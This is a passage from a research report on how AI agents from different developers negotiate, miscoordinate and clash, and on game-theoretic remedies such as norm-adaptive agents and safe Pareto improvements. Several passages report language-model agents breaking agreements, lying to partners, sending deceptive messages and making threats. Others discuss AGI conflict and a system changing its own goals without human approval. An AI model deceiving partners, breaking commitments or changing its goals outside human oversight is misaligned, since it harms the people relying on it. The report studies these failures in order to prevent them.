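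The last problem was that agents sometimes broke agreements they had made. In the game with the two 9-point projects, one agent proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted and bought exactly that. The proposer then worked out its best purchase from scratch, without mentioning the agreement in its private reasoning, and ordered 10 wood. This brought the total wood ordered to 12, so both got nothing. In another game, Qwen offered to take 6 stone and Claude agreed to take the other 4. Qwen then noticed that 10 stone would earn it 27 points, announced that it would take all 10, and told Claude to use "the remaining stone", although there would be none left.

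Qwen broke its promise for a better offer, which looks like ordinary defection, while the first agent seems simply to have forgotten. Yao and colleagues attribute both kinds of failure to agents not connecting what they said to what they later do. An experiment with Qwen and GPT-5 mini supports this explanation. When the agents could read each other's project details from the start, misunderstandings about the task fell from 37.5 to 1.0 per cent of rounds, and poor equal splits fell from 5.0 to 1.7 per cent. Broken commitments hardly changed, falling from 14.8 to 13.8 per cent. Agents also stuck to poor plans about twice as often, so the share of rounds with the best joint result did not improve.

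Many of the misunderstandings arose because both agents had projects named "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c", but with different requirements. In one conversation, each agent insisted that the other had misread what project_c needed, when each was correctly describing its own. The mismatch was over what a name meant, and it disappeared when the agents had full information.

Disagreements over fairness are harder to find in the results. Agents appealed to fairness in 23 per cent of overdrawn rounds and 12 per cent of the best rounds, but the researchers did not record whether the two agents in a round appealed to different standards. Agents also made little use of the obvious compromise of taking turns at the better deal. This would often have been fair when the same projects came up every round, but agents alternated throughout in only 2.2 per cent of those games.

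When an agent breaks its word, its partner cannot easily tell whether it forgot, cheated or meant something else. In one game, an agent promised to concentrate on silicon and then bought as much fibre as it could. Its partner wrote "They lied to me!" in its private notes. This distrust led the partner to make a false statement in the next round, when it said it was leaning towards fibre but bought 9 units of silicon. The first agent bought 5, which took the total above the supply of 10, and both scored zero.

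That sequence is what a serious conflict between mismatched agents might look like, but it comes from a single transcript, and threats appeared in only 2.4 per cent of rounds. The figures for threats, fairness appeals and broken commitments come from language models that read the transcripts, and their agreement with human readers on a sample of 40 rounds ranged from moderate to good.

### Other negotiations between different models

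Newer models from different developers seem to reach agreement easily when they haggle over a single sale. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiated with one another as buyers and sellers in a supply chain. Each of the three pairings completed 480 negotiations, and every one ended in a deal. Gemini captured 66.7 per cent of the gains from trade as a buyer, while Qwen kept 27.3 per cent as a seller. Gemini's demanding opening offers made little difference against a copy of itself that opened the same way, but they worked well against softer opponents. The different bargaining habits made the deals one-sided but did not prevent them. The developer of the softer agent would have a reason to make it tougher, and two tough agents might agree less often.

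*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) found that the partner's identity had almost no effect on a model's score. As a seller, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.518 against itself and 0.513 against Terra, another leading model. Terra scored 0.503 against itself and 0.504 against Claude.

Some evidence from older models, however, suggests that agents reach agreement more often with models from their own family. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of five kinds of market, although GPT-4o mini was an exception. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that agreement rates rose when both sides came from one model family, and suggests that related models interpret each other's proposals more easily. Both studies used GPT-4o-generation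 models. Developers may since have removed the difference by making their models better negotiators, or the newer tests may be too easy to reveal it.

The design of a negotiation can matter more than which agents take part. In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), all 135 runs in which models used their built-in reasoning ended without agreement. Under the same rules, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement when the agents had an extra component called a ledger.

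Agents may also break the deals they reach if nothing enforces them. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, drew groups of four agents from six Google, xAI and OpenAI models for a conquest game similar to Risk, in which players could talk in private and make non-binding promises. The agents closed a deal in 94.0 per cent of their negotiations and kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements. Their private reasoning showed that they had sent a deceptive message in 20.2 per cent of negotiations. Some betrayal was to be expected because only one player could win. Human players, who had the same incentive to betray, kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Neill and colleagues did not compare the mixed groups with groups made up of copies of one model.

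## Would more rational or more capable agents avoid the problem?

Some of the failures so far were mistakes. An agent that agreed to take 8 units of wood and then ordered 10 needed a better memory or more care, and later models may well have both. The mistake is harder to identify when two agents go to different concerts. In game theory, a player is rational if it chooses the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, but this definition doesn't specify what the player should believe about a stranger.

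### Rational players can miss each other

In the asymmetric concert game, the payoffs are (4, 1) if both players choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky and (0, 0) if they choose differently. An action is rationalisable if a player could still choose it when both players are rational, each knows the other is rational, each knows the other knows this, and so on without end.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, describe how to find the rationalisable actions in a two-player game. An action is dominated if some other way of playing would give the player a higher payoff whatever the partner did. The procedure removes all the dominated actions, looks for new ones in the smaller game, and repeats until none are left. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it immediately removes cooperation, leaving only defection. In the concert game,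 it removes nothing, because each player does best at whichever concert, Bach or Stravinsky, it expects its partner to attend.

The row player can go to hear Bach because it expects the column player to be there, which makes sense if the column player expects the row player at Bach, and so on. The column player can go to hear Stravinsky based on an equally consistent chain of expectations. They then both get nothing, although each reasoned correctly and assumed that the other would too.

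Rational players can fail to coordinate even when they prefer the same outcome. Brandl and Brandt discuss a game in which two players earn 2 points each if both choose one action, 1 point each if both choose another, and nothing if they differ. Both actions are rationalisable. Brandl and Brandt then add stricter conditions. A single belief about the partner must justify all the actions that a player might plausibly take, and those actions must remain plausible if the implausible ones are removed from the game. In almost every two-player game of pure opposition, these conditions leave only the actions that the players use in the game's one equilibrium. In the matching game, they still allow both players to choose the better action, both to choose the worse one, or each to choose either. Brandl and Brandt conclude that which equilibrium the players settle on "is a matter of convention".

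### Missing each other in equilibrium

Two players can fail to meet even if each has correct beliefs about how the other chooses. Besides the two equilibria in which they always meet, the concert game has one in which both choose at random. Let the row player go to hear Bach with probability p, and the column player with probability q. A player is willing to choose at random only if both concerts offer it the same expected payoff, so

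4q = 2(1 − q), which gives q = 1/3, and

p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 2/3.

Each player goes to its own favourite two times in three. The probability that they meet is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9.

The row player earns 4 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 ≈ 1.33 on average, and the column player earns 1 × 2/9 + 2 × 2/9 ≈ 0.67. Both would earn more if they always went to the same concert, whichever it was. They earn no more than they could guarantee themselves without knowing anything about each other. The row player can guarantee an average of 1.33 by choosing Bach one time in three, whatever its partner does, and the column player can guarantee 0.67 by choosing Bach two times in three.

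These payoffs are close to the averages of 1.30 and 0.70 that LOLA agents from different training runs earned in this game. Every round pays (4, 1), (2, 2) or nothing, so those averages imply that the LOLA pairs met at Bach in about 20 per cent of rounds and at Stravinsky in about 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for each in the random equilibrium.

The closeness may be chance. LOLA agents react to the previous round instead of drawing lots afresh each time, and Stastny and colleagues calculated the averages from only 40 randomly chosen pairs. Agents that never choose at random can also produce similar numbers. Suppose some training runs produce agents that always go to hear Bach, and the rest produce agents that always go to hear Stravinsky:

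| Agents | Row player | Column player | Share of rounds at the same concert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random equilibrium | 1.33 | 0.67 | 44% |
| LOLA, different runs | 1.30 | 0.70 | about 45% |
| Fixed habits, half of runs favour Bach | 1.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Fixed habits, three-quarters of runs favour Bach | 2.38 | 0.69 | 63% |

If the agents have fixed habits, the averages depend on how many runs happen to produce each habit. The LOLA result therefore doesn't show that the agents found the random equilibrium, or that mismatched agents will generally do about that well.

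### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, worked out what players need to know for their beliefs to form an equilibrium. A player's conjecture is its belief about what the other will do. In a two-player game, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that the other is rational. Here, "know" means to be certain.

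The proof is short. Suppose the row player thinks the column player might go to hear Stravinsky. The row player knows its partner's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that its partner is rational, so going to hear Stravinsky must be a best response to that conjecture. The same holds for anything the column player thinks the row player might do. Each player's conjecture therefore contains only best responses to the other's, as an equilibrium requires.

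Two separately trained agents can meet all of these conditions except knowing what the other expects. After self-play, the row agent may be certain that its partner will go to hear Bach, because its copies always did, while the column agent is just as certain that its partner will choose Stravinsky. Both may be rational, know the payoffs and know that the other is rational, but each has learned only what its own copies expect. Aumann and Brandenburger show that the condition of knowing the other's expectations can't simply be dropped.

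Telling the agents what their partners learned to expect might not help. Suppose each agent finds out and adapts without knowing that the other is doing the same. The row agent now goes to hear Stravinsky, the column agent goes to hear Bach, and they miss each other again. The theorem requires each agent to know what the other expects when they act, after any such adjustments.

Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how someone might know another person's conjecture. A car buyer may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and may even know the statistics, in which case she knows what he expects of her. They say they don't want to make too much of this story. Something similar could happen with a popular AI agent if outsiders had measured its behaviour and its developer knew their results. It would be less likely with a new or recently updated agent.

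Even when all the conditions hold, the players may not meet. Under the theorem, their conjectures form an equilibrium, but it could be the random one. If the row player thinks its partner will choose Bach with probability 1/3, and the column player thinks its partner will do so with probability 2/3, then both concerts look equally good to both players, and each can rationally choose either.

With three or more players, the theorem also requires a common prior, which means that the players' beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Agents from different companies would have little reason to start from the same prior.

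These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that players can also reach an equilibrium by accident, as two carmakers would if they happened to train their cars to keep to the same side of the road.

### Can agents learn what to expect?

Agents that meet repeatedly could learn about each other as they play. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who start an endlessly repeated game with their own beliefs about the others' strategies and update those beliefs using Bayes' rule. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately. Because they also choose the best response to their predictions, they end up close to an equilibrium.

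The condition on initial beliefs is, roughly, that a player must not have ruled out in advance what its partner actually does. An agent that has seen only its own convention in training may violate it by giving every other convention a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. A designer could avoid this by making the agent consider a wide range of strategies.

In 1997, however, the economist John Nachbar showed that a wide range may not be enough. In many repeated games, if the players are prepared to learn any strategy in a sufficiently varied set, the best response to those beliefs can lie outside the set. At least one player then behaves in a way the other was not prepared to learn. Rational learning alone therefore can't guarantee that agents will learn to predict each other, although Nachbar's result doesn't rule it out.

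Accurate predictions don't guarantee cooperation either. The data-link agents in the earlier example defected in every round after the first. A learner in their position would soon correctly predict that its partner would defect, and its best response would be to defect too. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so the players could have learned just as Kalai and Lehrer describe and still do badly. Agent A would never discover that leaving gaps between its files could restore cooperation, because it would have no reason to try.

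A learner would probably do better in the concert game because it could detect that it was earning nothing and that its partner always went to the other concert. The tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions had 100 rounds to detect this, and if just one of them had been able to switch concerts, both would have started to score.

### The case for optimism

More capable agents should be better at preventing a mismatch, because they can model a partner from its first few moves, ask what it intends to do and suggest a plan. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that better communication and reasoning about others will tend to reduce miscoordination, though it may remain a risk in the near term. They expect the remaining problems to arise mainly when agents can't use these abilities, such as when they must decide in a split second or keep information private. They also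 suggest that agents built on the same model may find it easier to reason about one another.

Agents with different interests could benefit too. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems might help settle disputes by searching more possible agreements than people could, monitoring whether each side keeps its commitments, or acting as mediators.

Developers also have good reason to prepare their agents to work with agents trained by others. A company whose purchasing agent could deal only with copies of itself would lose sales, and it would probably notice. But in 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation. Greater ability doesn't guarantee better coordination either. Larger language models sometimes did worse in the cat-dog game, as did models that reasoned for longer.

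Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider much more capable systems. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In one part of the series, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton argues that rational agents end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them for one of three main reasons:

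- **Private information.** One side doesn't know how strong the other is or how much it is willing to lose, and the other has reasons not to reveal this.
- **Inability to commit.** Both sides would like to promise peace, but neither can trust the other to keep the promise.
- **Miscoordination.** A peaceful agreement is available, but the two sides don't act on the same one. Clifton uses the word for agents with different interests as well as for those that want the same outcome.

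Advanced AI systems might be much better than people at dealing with private information and broken promises. An AI system could let its rival inspect a copy of it to check its intentions. If it had a secret weakness, copies of both systems could inspect each other and report only what a deal required. Two systems could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton cites a proof that agents able to make conditional commitments and share a random signal can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could secure alone.

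But there may be many such outcomes, and the proof doesn't establish which one the agents will choose. In the contract game, both contracts and the coin toss would qualify. The abilities that solve the problems of secrecy and trust therefore don't solve the problem of choosing among outcomes, which the agents also faced in the concert game.

### When it pays to be inflexible

Hammond and colleagues are less optimistic about conflict than about miscoordination. They warn that more capable agents may produce worse outcomes if their goals differ. People and companies may adopt AI agents to gain an advantage over their rivals, and these agents could make conflicts faster and larger.

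One way to gain an advantage is to give up the freedom to compromise. In their 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues quote an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A buyer's representative can pay at most $16,000 for a house, and the board that set the limit can't meet again for months. If the seller knows this, the buyer gets the house for $16,000. But if the seller has already committed himself to a minimum of $19,000, there is no sale. They liken a trained agent to the representative, since its policy may commit it to one way of dividing the gains before it meets anyone.

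The contract game shows why a rational principal might choose such a commitment. Suppose each agent can either stay open to both contracts or commit to its favourite. Two open agents toss a coin, for an expected 2.5 points each:

| | Supplier open | Supplier committed to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer open** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 3 |
| **Buyer committed to A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer thinks the supplier will commit with probability c, the buyer should commit when

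3(1 − c) > 2.5(1 − c) + 2c,

which is true if c is below 1/5. Suppose each side puts the chance at one in ten. Committing then has an expected value of 2.7 points, compared with 2.45 for staying open, so both commit and both get nothing. They have acted rationally on their beliefs, but the beliefs were wrong.

Rational agents are more careful when a clash would be worse. If two committed agents would each lose 10 points instead of getting nothing, committing is worthwhile only if c is below 1/25. Still, an agent that is confident enough will take the risk, and more people may get hurt if it is wrong.

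Better forecasting helps only up to a point. The supplier's decision to commit depends on what it expects the buyer to do, so each agent has to forecast the other's forecast. Inspection would help if one agent looked before deciding. A buyer that sees the supplier has committed to contract B should accept it, for 2 points. But this gives the supplier a reason to commit early and the buyer a reason to commit before looking. Clifton therefore argues that even agents that are excellent at commitment and disclosure will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others have committed to. He suggests that fallback rules for clashing commitments could reduce the danger.

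Greater ability to commit can also make a clash harder to undo. Two people who have each sworn never to give in can usually find an excuse to do so, but a program that can prove it will never back down may be unable to. Clifton also warns that partial progress could be worse than none, because agents that can make threats more believable but can't prevent them from failing may make more threats and carry out more of them.

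Even perfect training would not necessarily prevent conflict. Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two agents can each be optimal for their own welfare function and still punish each other indefinitely. Each agent follows its preferred pattern until its partner first departs from it, then always chooses the action that puts the lowest cap on the partner's payoff.

In the concert game, such agents can end up punishing each other indefinitely. Suppose an egalitarian row agent first goes to hear Stravinsky, the column agent's favourite, and a utilitarian column agent first goes to hear Bach, the row agent's favourite. Each sees the other depart from the pattern it expected and starts to punish it. The row agent switches to Bach, where its partner can earn at most 1 point, and the column agent switches to Stravinsky, where its partner can earn at most 2. Each then stays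 at its own favourite concert, and neither earns anything.

The order in which AI systems gain new abilities could also matter. Clifton points out that early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another or build trustworthy successors. Building more transparent systems could take time, and a side that stopped to do it might fall behind its rivals. Some systems may always be too complex to inspect fully.

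### What imperfect reasoning adds

Real agents are not fully rational, and this can add to the risk. A rigid habit can keep an agent using a losing strategy long after it has enough evidence to change. An agent that misjudges its partner's gain can wrongly conclude that the partner defected. And an agent can treat its own convention as natural when a partner would find another one just as obvious, as Gemini and GPT-5.2 did with the light in the cat-dog game. Self-play encourages this mistake, because every partner the agent meets in training shares its convention.

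Clifton worries that AI systems that learn from people could copy biases that make people more aggressive than they would want to be on reflection. An AI system could also learn to value conflict itself. If a training program keeps the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own points to make others lose more. Clifton also describes an unforgiving agent that would rather punish its partner forever than accept a settlement it dislikes. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither had chosen to. Better reasoning wouldn't stop them, because they would be getting what they wanted. He considers extreme cases unlikely, but a milder taste for punishment would still leave fewer agreements that both sides preferred to fighting.

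Weak bargaining skills can sometimes prevent a conflict, because an agent that agrees too easily is unlikely to get into a standoff, though it may get poor deals. In the contract game, an agent that never thinks of committing gets 2 points when its partner has committed, while a shrewder agent that also commits gets nothing. Some language models already behave a little like the less strategic agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, readily accepted proposals in the resource game.

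However, yielding does not always prevent coordination failure. Two agents that each went to their partner's favourite concert earned nothing. Yielding works best if only one side does it, or if both have agreed on what to do when neither insists. A yielding agent's principal also has a reason to make it tougher. If agents learn to hold out before they learn to recognise when a partner can't give way, they could become more prone to conflict as they improve.

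## How can agents be made flexible without being exploited?

Two agents that never give way will clash, and an agent that always gives way will get poor deals. Stastny and colleagues tried a policy between these extremes, which they call norm-adaptive. An agent with this policy can follow at least two norms, each reflecting a different idea of fairness, and chooses among them based on what it has observed during play. They define a norm as the behaviour that counts as proper, a rule for judging when a player has departed from it, and a punishment policy.

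### Checking for disagreement before punishing

To build such an agent, the researchers modified their tit-for-tat method. The designer gives the agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one, and the agent starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference. If its partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects defection after this check. The earlier agents lacked this check, so in the asymmetric Coin Game they punished partners that were simply following a different idea of fairness.

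In one concert game, the row and column agents receive payoffs of (4, 1) if both go to hear Bach and (2, 2) if both go to hear Stravinsky. The row agent accepts both the utilitarian and the inequity-averse welfare functions, while the column agent accepts only the inequity-averse one. If the row agent starts with the utilitarian function, it goes to hear Bach while the column agent goes to hear Stravinsky, and both get nothing. The row agent recognises its partner's choice as inequity-averse and chooses again at random between its two functions. If it does this after every failed round, with equal odds, the pair loses two rounds on average before settling on Stravinsky.

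Suppose the row agent accepts only the utilitarian function. It may notice the disagreement and draw again, but it can only draw the same function, so the agents never meet. A larger set helps only if it contains a function the partner also accepts. A row agent that adds the Nash product would sometimes alternate between concerts. While alternating, it would still miss half the concerts attended by a partner that always goes to hear Stravinsky.

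In tests of the concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets of accepted functions did not overlap. Flexibility also helped in the asymmetric Coin Game, where a utilitarian first player and an inequity-averse second player scored only 0.12 out of 1 when neither was flexible. The score rose to 0.69 when the second player accepted both functions, and to 0.91 when the first player did. Making both flexible also gave 0.91. One flexible agent was therefore enough to prevent most of the failure, although the size of the improvement depended on which agent was flexible.

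These agents had an easy task, because the researchers wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching procedure by hand. An agent could still mistake a partner for a cheat if the partner's idea of fairness wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce that risk, but it would also help real cheats, since an agent might excuse any selfish move that fits a function on its list.

### The price of flexibility

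A flexible agent usually ends up following the norm of an inflexible partner. A flexible agent can also take advantage of another flexible agent by favouring its own preferred function when they redraw. Suppose two agents are choosing between two functions, and one picks its favourite 90 per cent of the time while the other chooses evenly. They match as quickly as two agents that both choose evenly, but nine times out of ten they settle on the first agent's favourite. If each agent favours a different function 90 per cent of the time, they lose between four and five rounds on average before they match, compared with one round if both choose evenly.

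In their 2021 draft, Stastny and colleagues studied this trade-off by letting agents announce which welfare functions they would accept. If the two sets overlap, the agents pick a function from the overlap at random and both follow it. Otherwise, the row agent acts as a utilitarian and the column agent as an inequity-averse player. The average payoffs in the concert game were:

| | Column announces utilitarian | Column announces inequity-averse | Column announces both |
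|---|---|---|---|
| **Row announces utilitarian** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row announces inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row announces both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

A row player that announces both functions gets at least 2, and a column player that does so gets at least 1, whatever the other player announces. But both players being flexible is not an equilibrium. If the column player announces both functions, the row player can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian one. Likewise, if the row player announces both, the column player can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by announcing only the inequity-averse one. If each player announces only the function that favors it, both get nothing.

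A player gains by insisting only if it thinks the other's probability of insisting is below one third. In one equilibrium, each insists with a probability of exactly one third. They then clash in one meeting out of nine and get average payoffs of 2.67 and 1.33, twice as much as in the random equilibrium without announcements. So the protocol helps a good deal even when neither side can be trusted to stay flexible.

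Two drivers choosing a side of the road can be flexible without being exploited, because neither loses anything by announcing that they will accept either side.

Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well inflexible agents can do together. Suppose a utilitarian policy and an egalitarian policy each form an equilibrium with their own kind. The row player can't get more than 2 from an egalitarian column player, because otherwise it would have a reason to leave the egalitarian equilibrium. For the same reason, the column player can't get more than 1 from a utilitarian row player. A mismatched pair therefore earns at most (2, 1), which is what each would get by giving way, and better communication can't remove this limit. Two flexible agents average (3, 1.5), so at least one of them can gain by becoming less flexible.

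### What developers could agree on beforehand

The problem disappears if the principals agree on one welfare function and train agents that maximise it. Stastny and colleagues think this may be easy in small games but that full coordination will probably be impractical for complex systems. They suggest that developers look for ways to get most of the benefit from a limited agreement.

Developers who agree on one welfare function must still settle several details. They need a way to compare one company's gains with the other's if they use the utilitarian function, and must agree on what each side would get without a deal if they use the Nash product. If the solution is to take turns, they need a rule for who goes first. They also need to settle what counts as defection, how long punishment lasts, and what the agents do if they still disagree.

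Developers only need one welfare function that all of them are willing to include, even if they disagree about which is best. Suppose two developers each choose from the four functions at random. Their sets overlap with probability 1/4 if each picks one, 5/6 if each picks two, and 1 if each picks three. Real companies would not choose at random, since each has a reason to leave out functions that favour the other side. A firm commitment to include one particular function would therefore help more than a long list.

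In a symmetric game, a tie-breaking rule may be enough. For the contract game, developers could choose a public source of random numbers and agree that an even number means contract A and an odd number means contract B. In an asymmetric game, they would also have to agree on the probability of each outcome, and the draft describes reaching that agreement as another bargaining problem.

Developers could also agree on a service instead of a principle. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) proposes a mediator that agents may allow to choose their actions. In a two-player game, delegating an action is never worse than taking the same action directly. Using this mediator is therefore less risky than using one that punishes players who refuse to delegate, since the punishment can also hurt those who did delegate. An agent could join without knowing whether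 its partner would, but it would have to trust the mediator to follow the agreed procedure.

### Limiting the damage without agreeing on fairness

Another approach is to make disagreement less harmful without settling who should get the better deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider principals that jointly change their agents' instructions. The principals might tell the agents to ignore some actions, or to value outcomes differently from how the principals do. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal does at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played.

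*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The meeting takes place only if both assistants choose the same one of three slots. Otherwise, both principals get nothing. Slot 1 gives the first principal 3 points and the second 1, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each principal 1 point.

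Each principal might expect the other to yield, and so tell its assistant to insist on the principal's favourite slot. One assistant then chooses slot 1, the other chooses slot 2, and nobody meets. Tossing a coin between these slots would give each principal an expected 2 points, but a principal that is more than two-thirds sure of getting its favourite would refuse. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) that principals may also exaggerate how sure they are to get a better offer.

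DiGiovanni and colleagues instead add a renegotiation step to each assistant's program. The program first checks whether its partner also has such a step. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done together. If they would have chosen different slots, and both renegotiation steps propose slot 3 as the replacement, the assistants choose slot 3. In every other case they follow their original programs:

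| What the original programs would do | Payoffs without renegotiation | Payoffs with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| One chooses slot 1, the other slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A principal that expected to win with its original program can accept the change, because it would still win in the same cases. The principals don't have to agree on who would have yielded. But they gain less than they would from the coin toss if the programs clash.

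Both sides must propose the same replacement, or they will have to bargain over that too. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each player is willing to renegotiate to the point where both get the lowest payoff they could receive in any efficient outcome. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well in expectation by being willing to do this. The resulting payoff is 1 point each in the scheduling game and 2 points each in the contract game. They also show that the method can't guarantee more than this.

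The same idea could prevent active damage. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that two parties about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning as the war would have. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something that does not matter to its principal, and cares about it slightly more than its original goal. Anyone who wants to threaten the agent then has a reason to target the surrogate goal, and if they carry out the threat, the principal loses nothing it values.

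### Does a softer landing encourage tougher bargaining?

A safe improvement protects the principals if their original strategies stay the same. But the principals may choose tougher strategies once they know that a clash will do less harm, much as insurance can make people less careful.

In the earlier version of the contract game with commitments, two committed agents get nothing. In the equilibrium where both agents use the same strategy, each commits one time in five and gets 2.4 on average. Suppose the principals arrange that two committed agents get 2 each, which is what an open agent gets from a committed one. No outcome is worse than before, but committing no longer carries any risk, so both agents always commit and get only 2 each. The arrangement would still be worth having if clashes were disastrous, or if principals often misjudged each other.

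DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that a principal might impose before it agrees to such an arrangement. The first requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if its partner had refused to take part. The second requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known about that refusal before setting them. Suppose an agent always demands 60 per cent of the gains because it expects the arrangement to make disagreement less harmful, but would have demanded 50 if it had known that its partner would refuse. It meets the first condition but breaks the second. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary, and it would be hard to check what an agent would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

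Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by improving all the outcomes together, so that toughness pays neither more nor less than before. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 points and the second none. It never would, because swerving is always better for it. But this unused outcome has a higher total than any in the table, and the players can share it. They commit to play a substitute game in which they only announce "dare" or "swerve", and then to take whatever actions and make whatever payments produce these results:

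| | Announce "dare" | Announce "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Announce "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if one player announces "dare" and the other announces "swerve", the second concedes and the first gives the second 3 of the 8 points. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same strategic choice as before. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each player dares one time in six in both games, but their average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83.

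This method can't help in the original contract game. The two contracts are already efficient, so each player's payoffs of 2 and 3 must stay the same. The only rescaling that leaves both numbers unchanged also leaves 0 unchanged, so both players still get 0 if negotiation fails.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a way round this if the players can make payments to an outsider. In the contract game, if the agents named different contracts, the companies would still sign one of them but would pay the whole gain of 5 points to an investor. The agents would have the same reason to match as before, because their companies would gain nothing from a mismatch. The investor would buy the right to these payments in advance. Agents playing the random equilibrium fail to match 52 per cent of the time, so the right is worth 2.6 points. Splitting that price raises each company's average from 1.2 to 2.5,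 the same as a fair coin toss would give.

The scheme works only if the investor can't influence the agents and the companies make no other commitments before the sale. They also must not learn the price until after play, since it could reveal what the investor expects the agents to do. Agreeing on a coin toss may be simpler, unless one company is confident of getting its favourite contract.

### What the guarantees assume

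The scheduling example assumes that each program can read the other's code and verify that it contains a renegotiation step. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is idealised, but suggest that something similar could work with laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones, or with contracts that run automatically on a blockchain. It would be harder with a neural network, because its parameters do not readily show how it would treat a different partner.

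Readable code can also make matters worse. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more believable and so more attractive. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that the principals choose their programs independently and are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

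Substitute games depend instead on the assumption, made in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that once players have removed the actions that are clearly bad for them, they will play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way. This is doubtful for some of today's agents, since language models played the cat-dog game differently when Hayler and colleagues changed only the labels of its signals. An agent that swerves in a game about cars might refuse to yield in a substitute game about abstract tokens, and the guarantee would then fail.

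A safe improvement on a principal's original instructions may still not be the best choice for that principal, because other instructions could be even better. DiGiovanni also worries that developers could accidentally rule out these methods. For example, a rule that an AI system must never change its goals without human approval would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human can be reached. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for such cases, but developers may reasonably hesitate to let a system change its own goals.

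Finally, the principals may prefer different improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Payments made improvements possible much more often, but tended to make the choice among them more contentious, since every payment benefits one side at the other's expense. Principals that can't agree may need someone else to choose. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the theory to an outside party that decides which game two players face. An online marketplace could use this approach to set its negotiation rules without predicting which equilibrium the agents will reach.

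### Testing agents together before deployment

Developers can't tell from self-play whether any of these safeguards work. Stastny and colleagues therefore argued in 2021 that researchers should test cooperation methods in cross-play, using games with several competing cooperative outcomes.

A useful test would include each agent's score with a copy of itself and have every agent play both roles. With one agent from each of ten developers, there are 45 pairs of different agents and 90 ways to assign the roles, before counting different versions of each agent. The games should give agents opportunities to retaliate, since self-play can hide a harsh punishment policy. Detecting rare failures takes many games, because a pair that plays 300 games without retaliating could have a true retaliation rate of about 1 per cent.

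Two companies could run such a test before connecting their agents, and a marketplace could require one before admitting a new agent. An independent laboratory or a public institute would be a better tester for general-purpose models, because companies may not want to give rivals early access. The tester would not need to see a model's parameters. Hayler and colleagues compared models from five developers by having them play or write programs.

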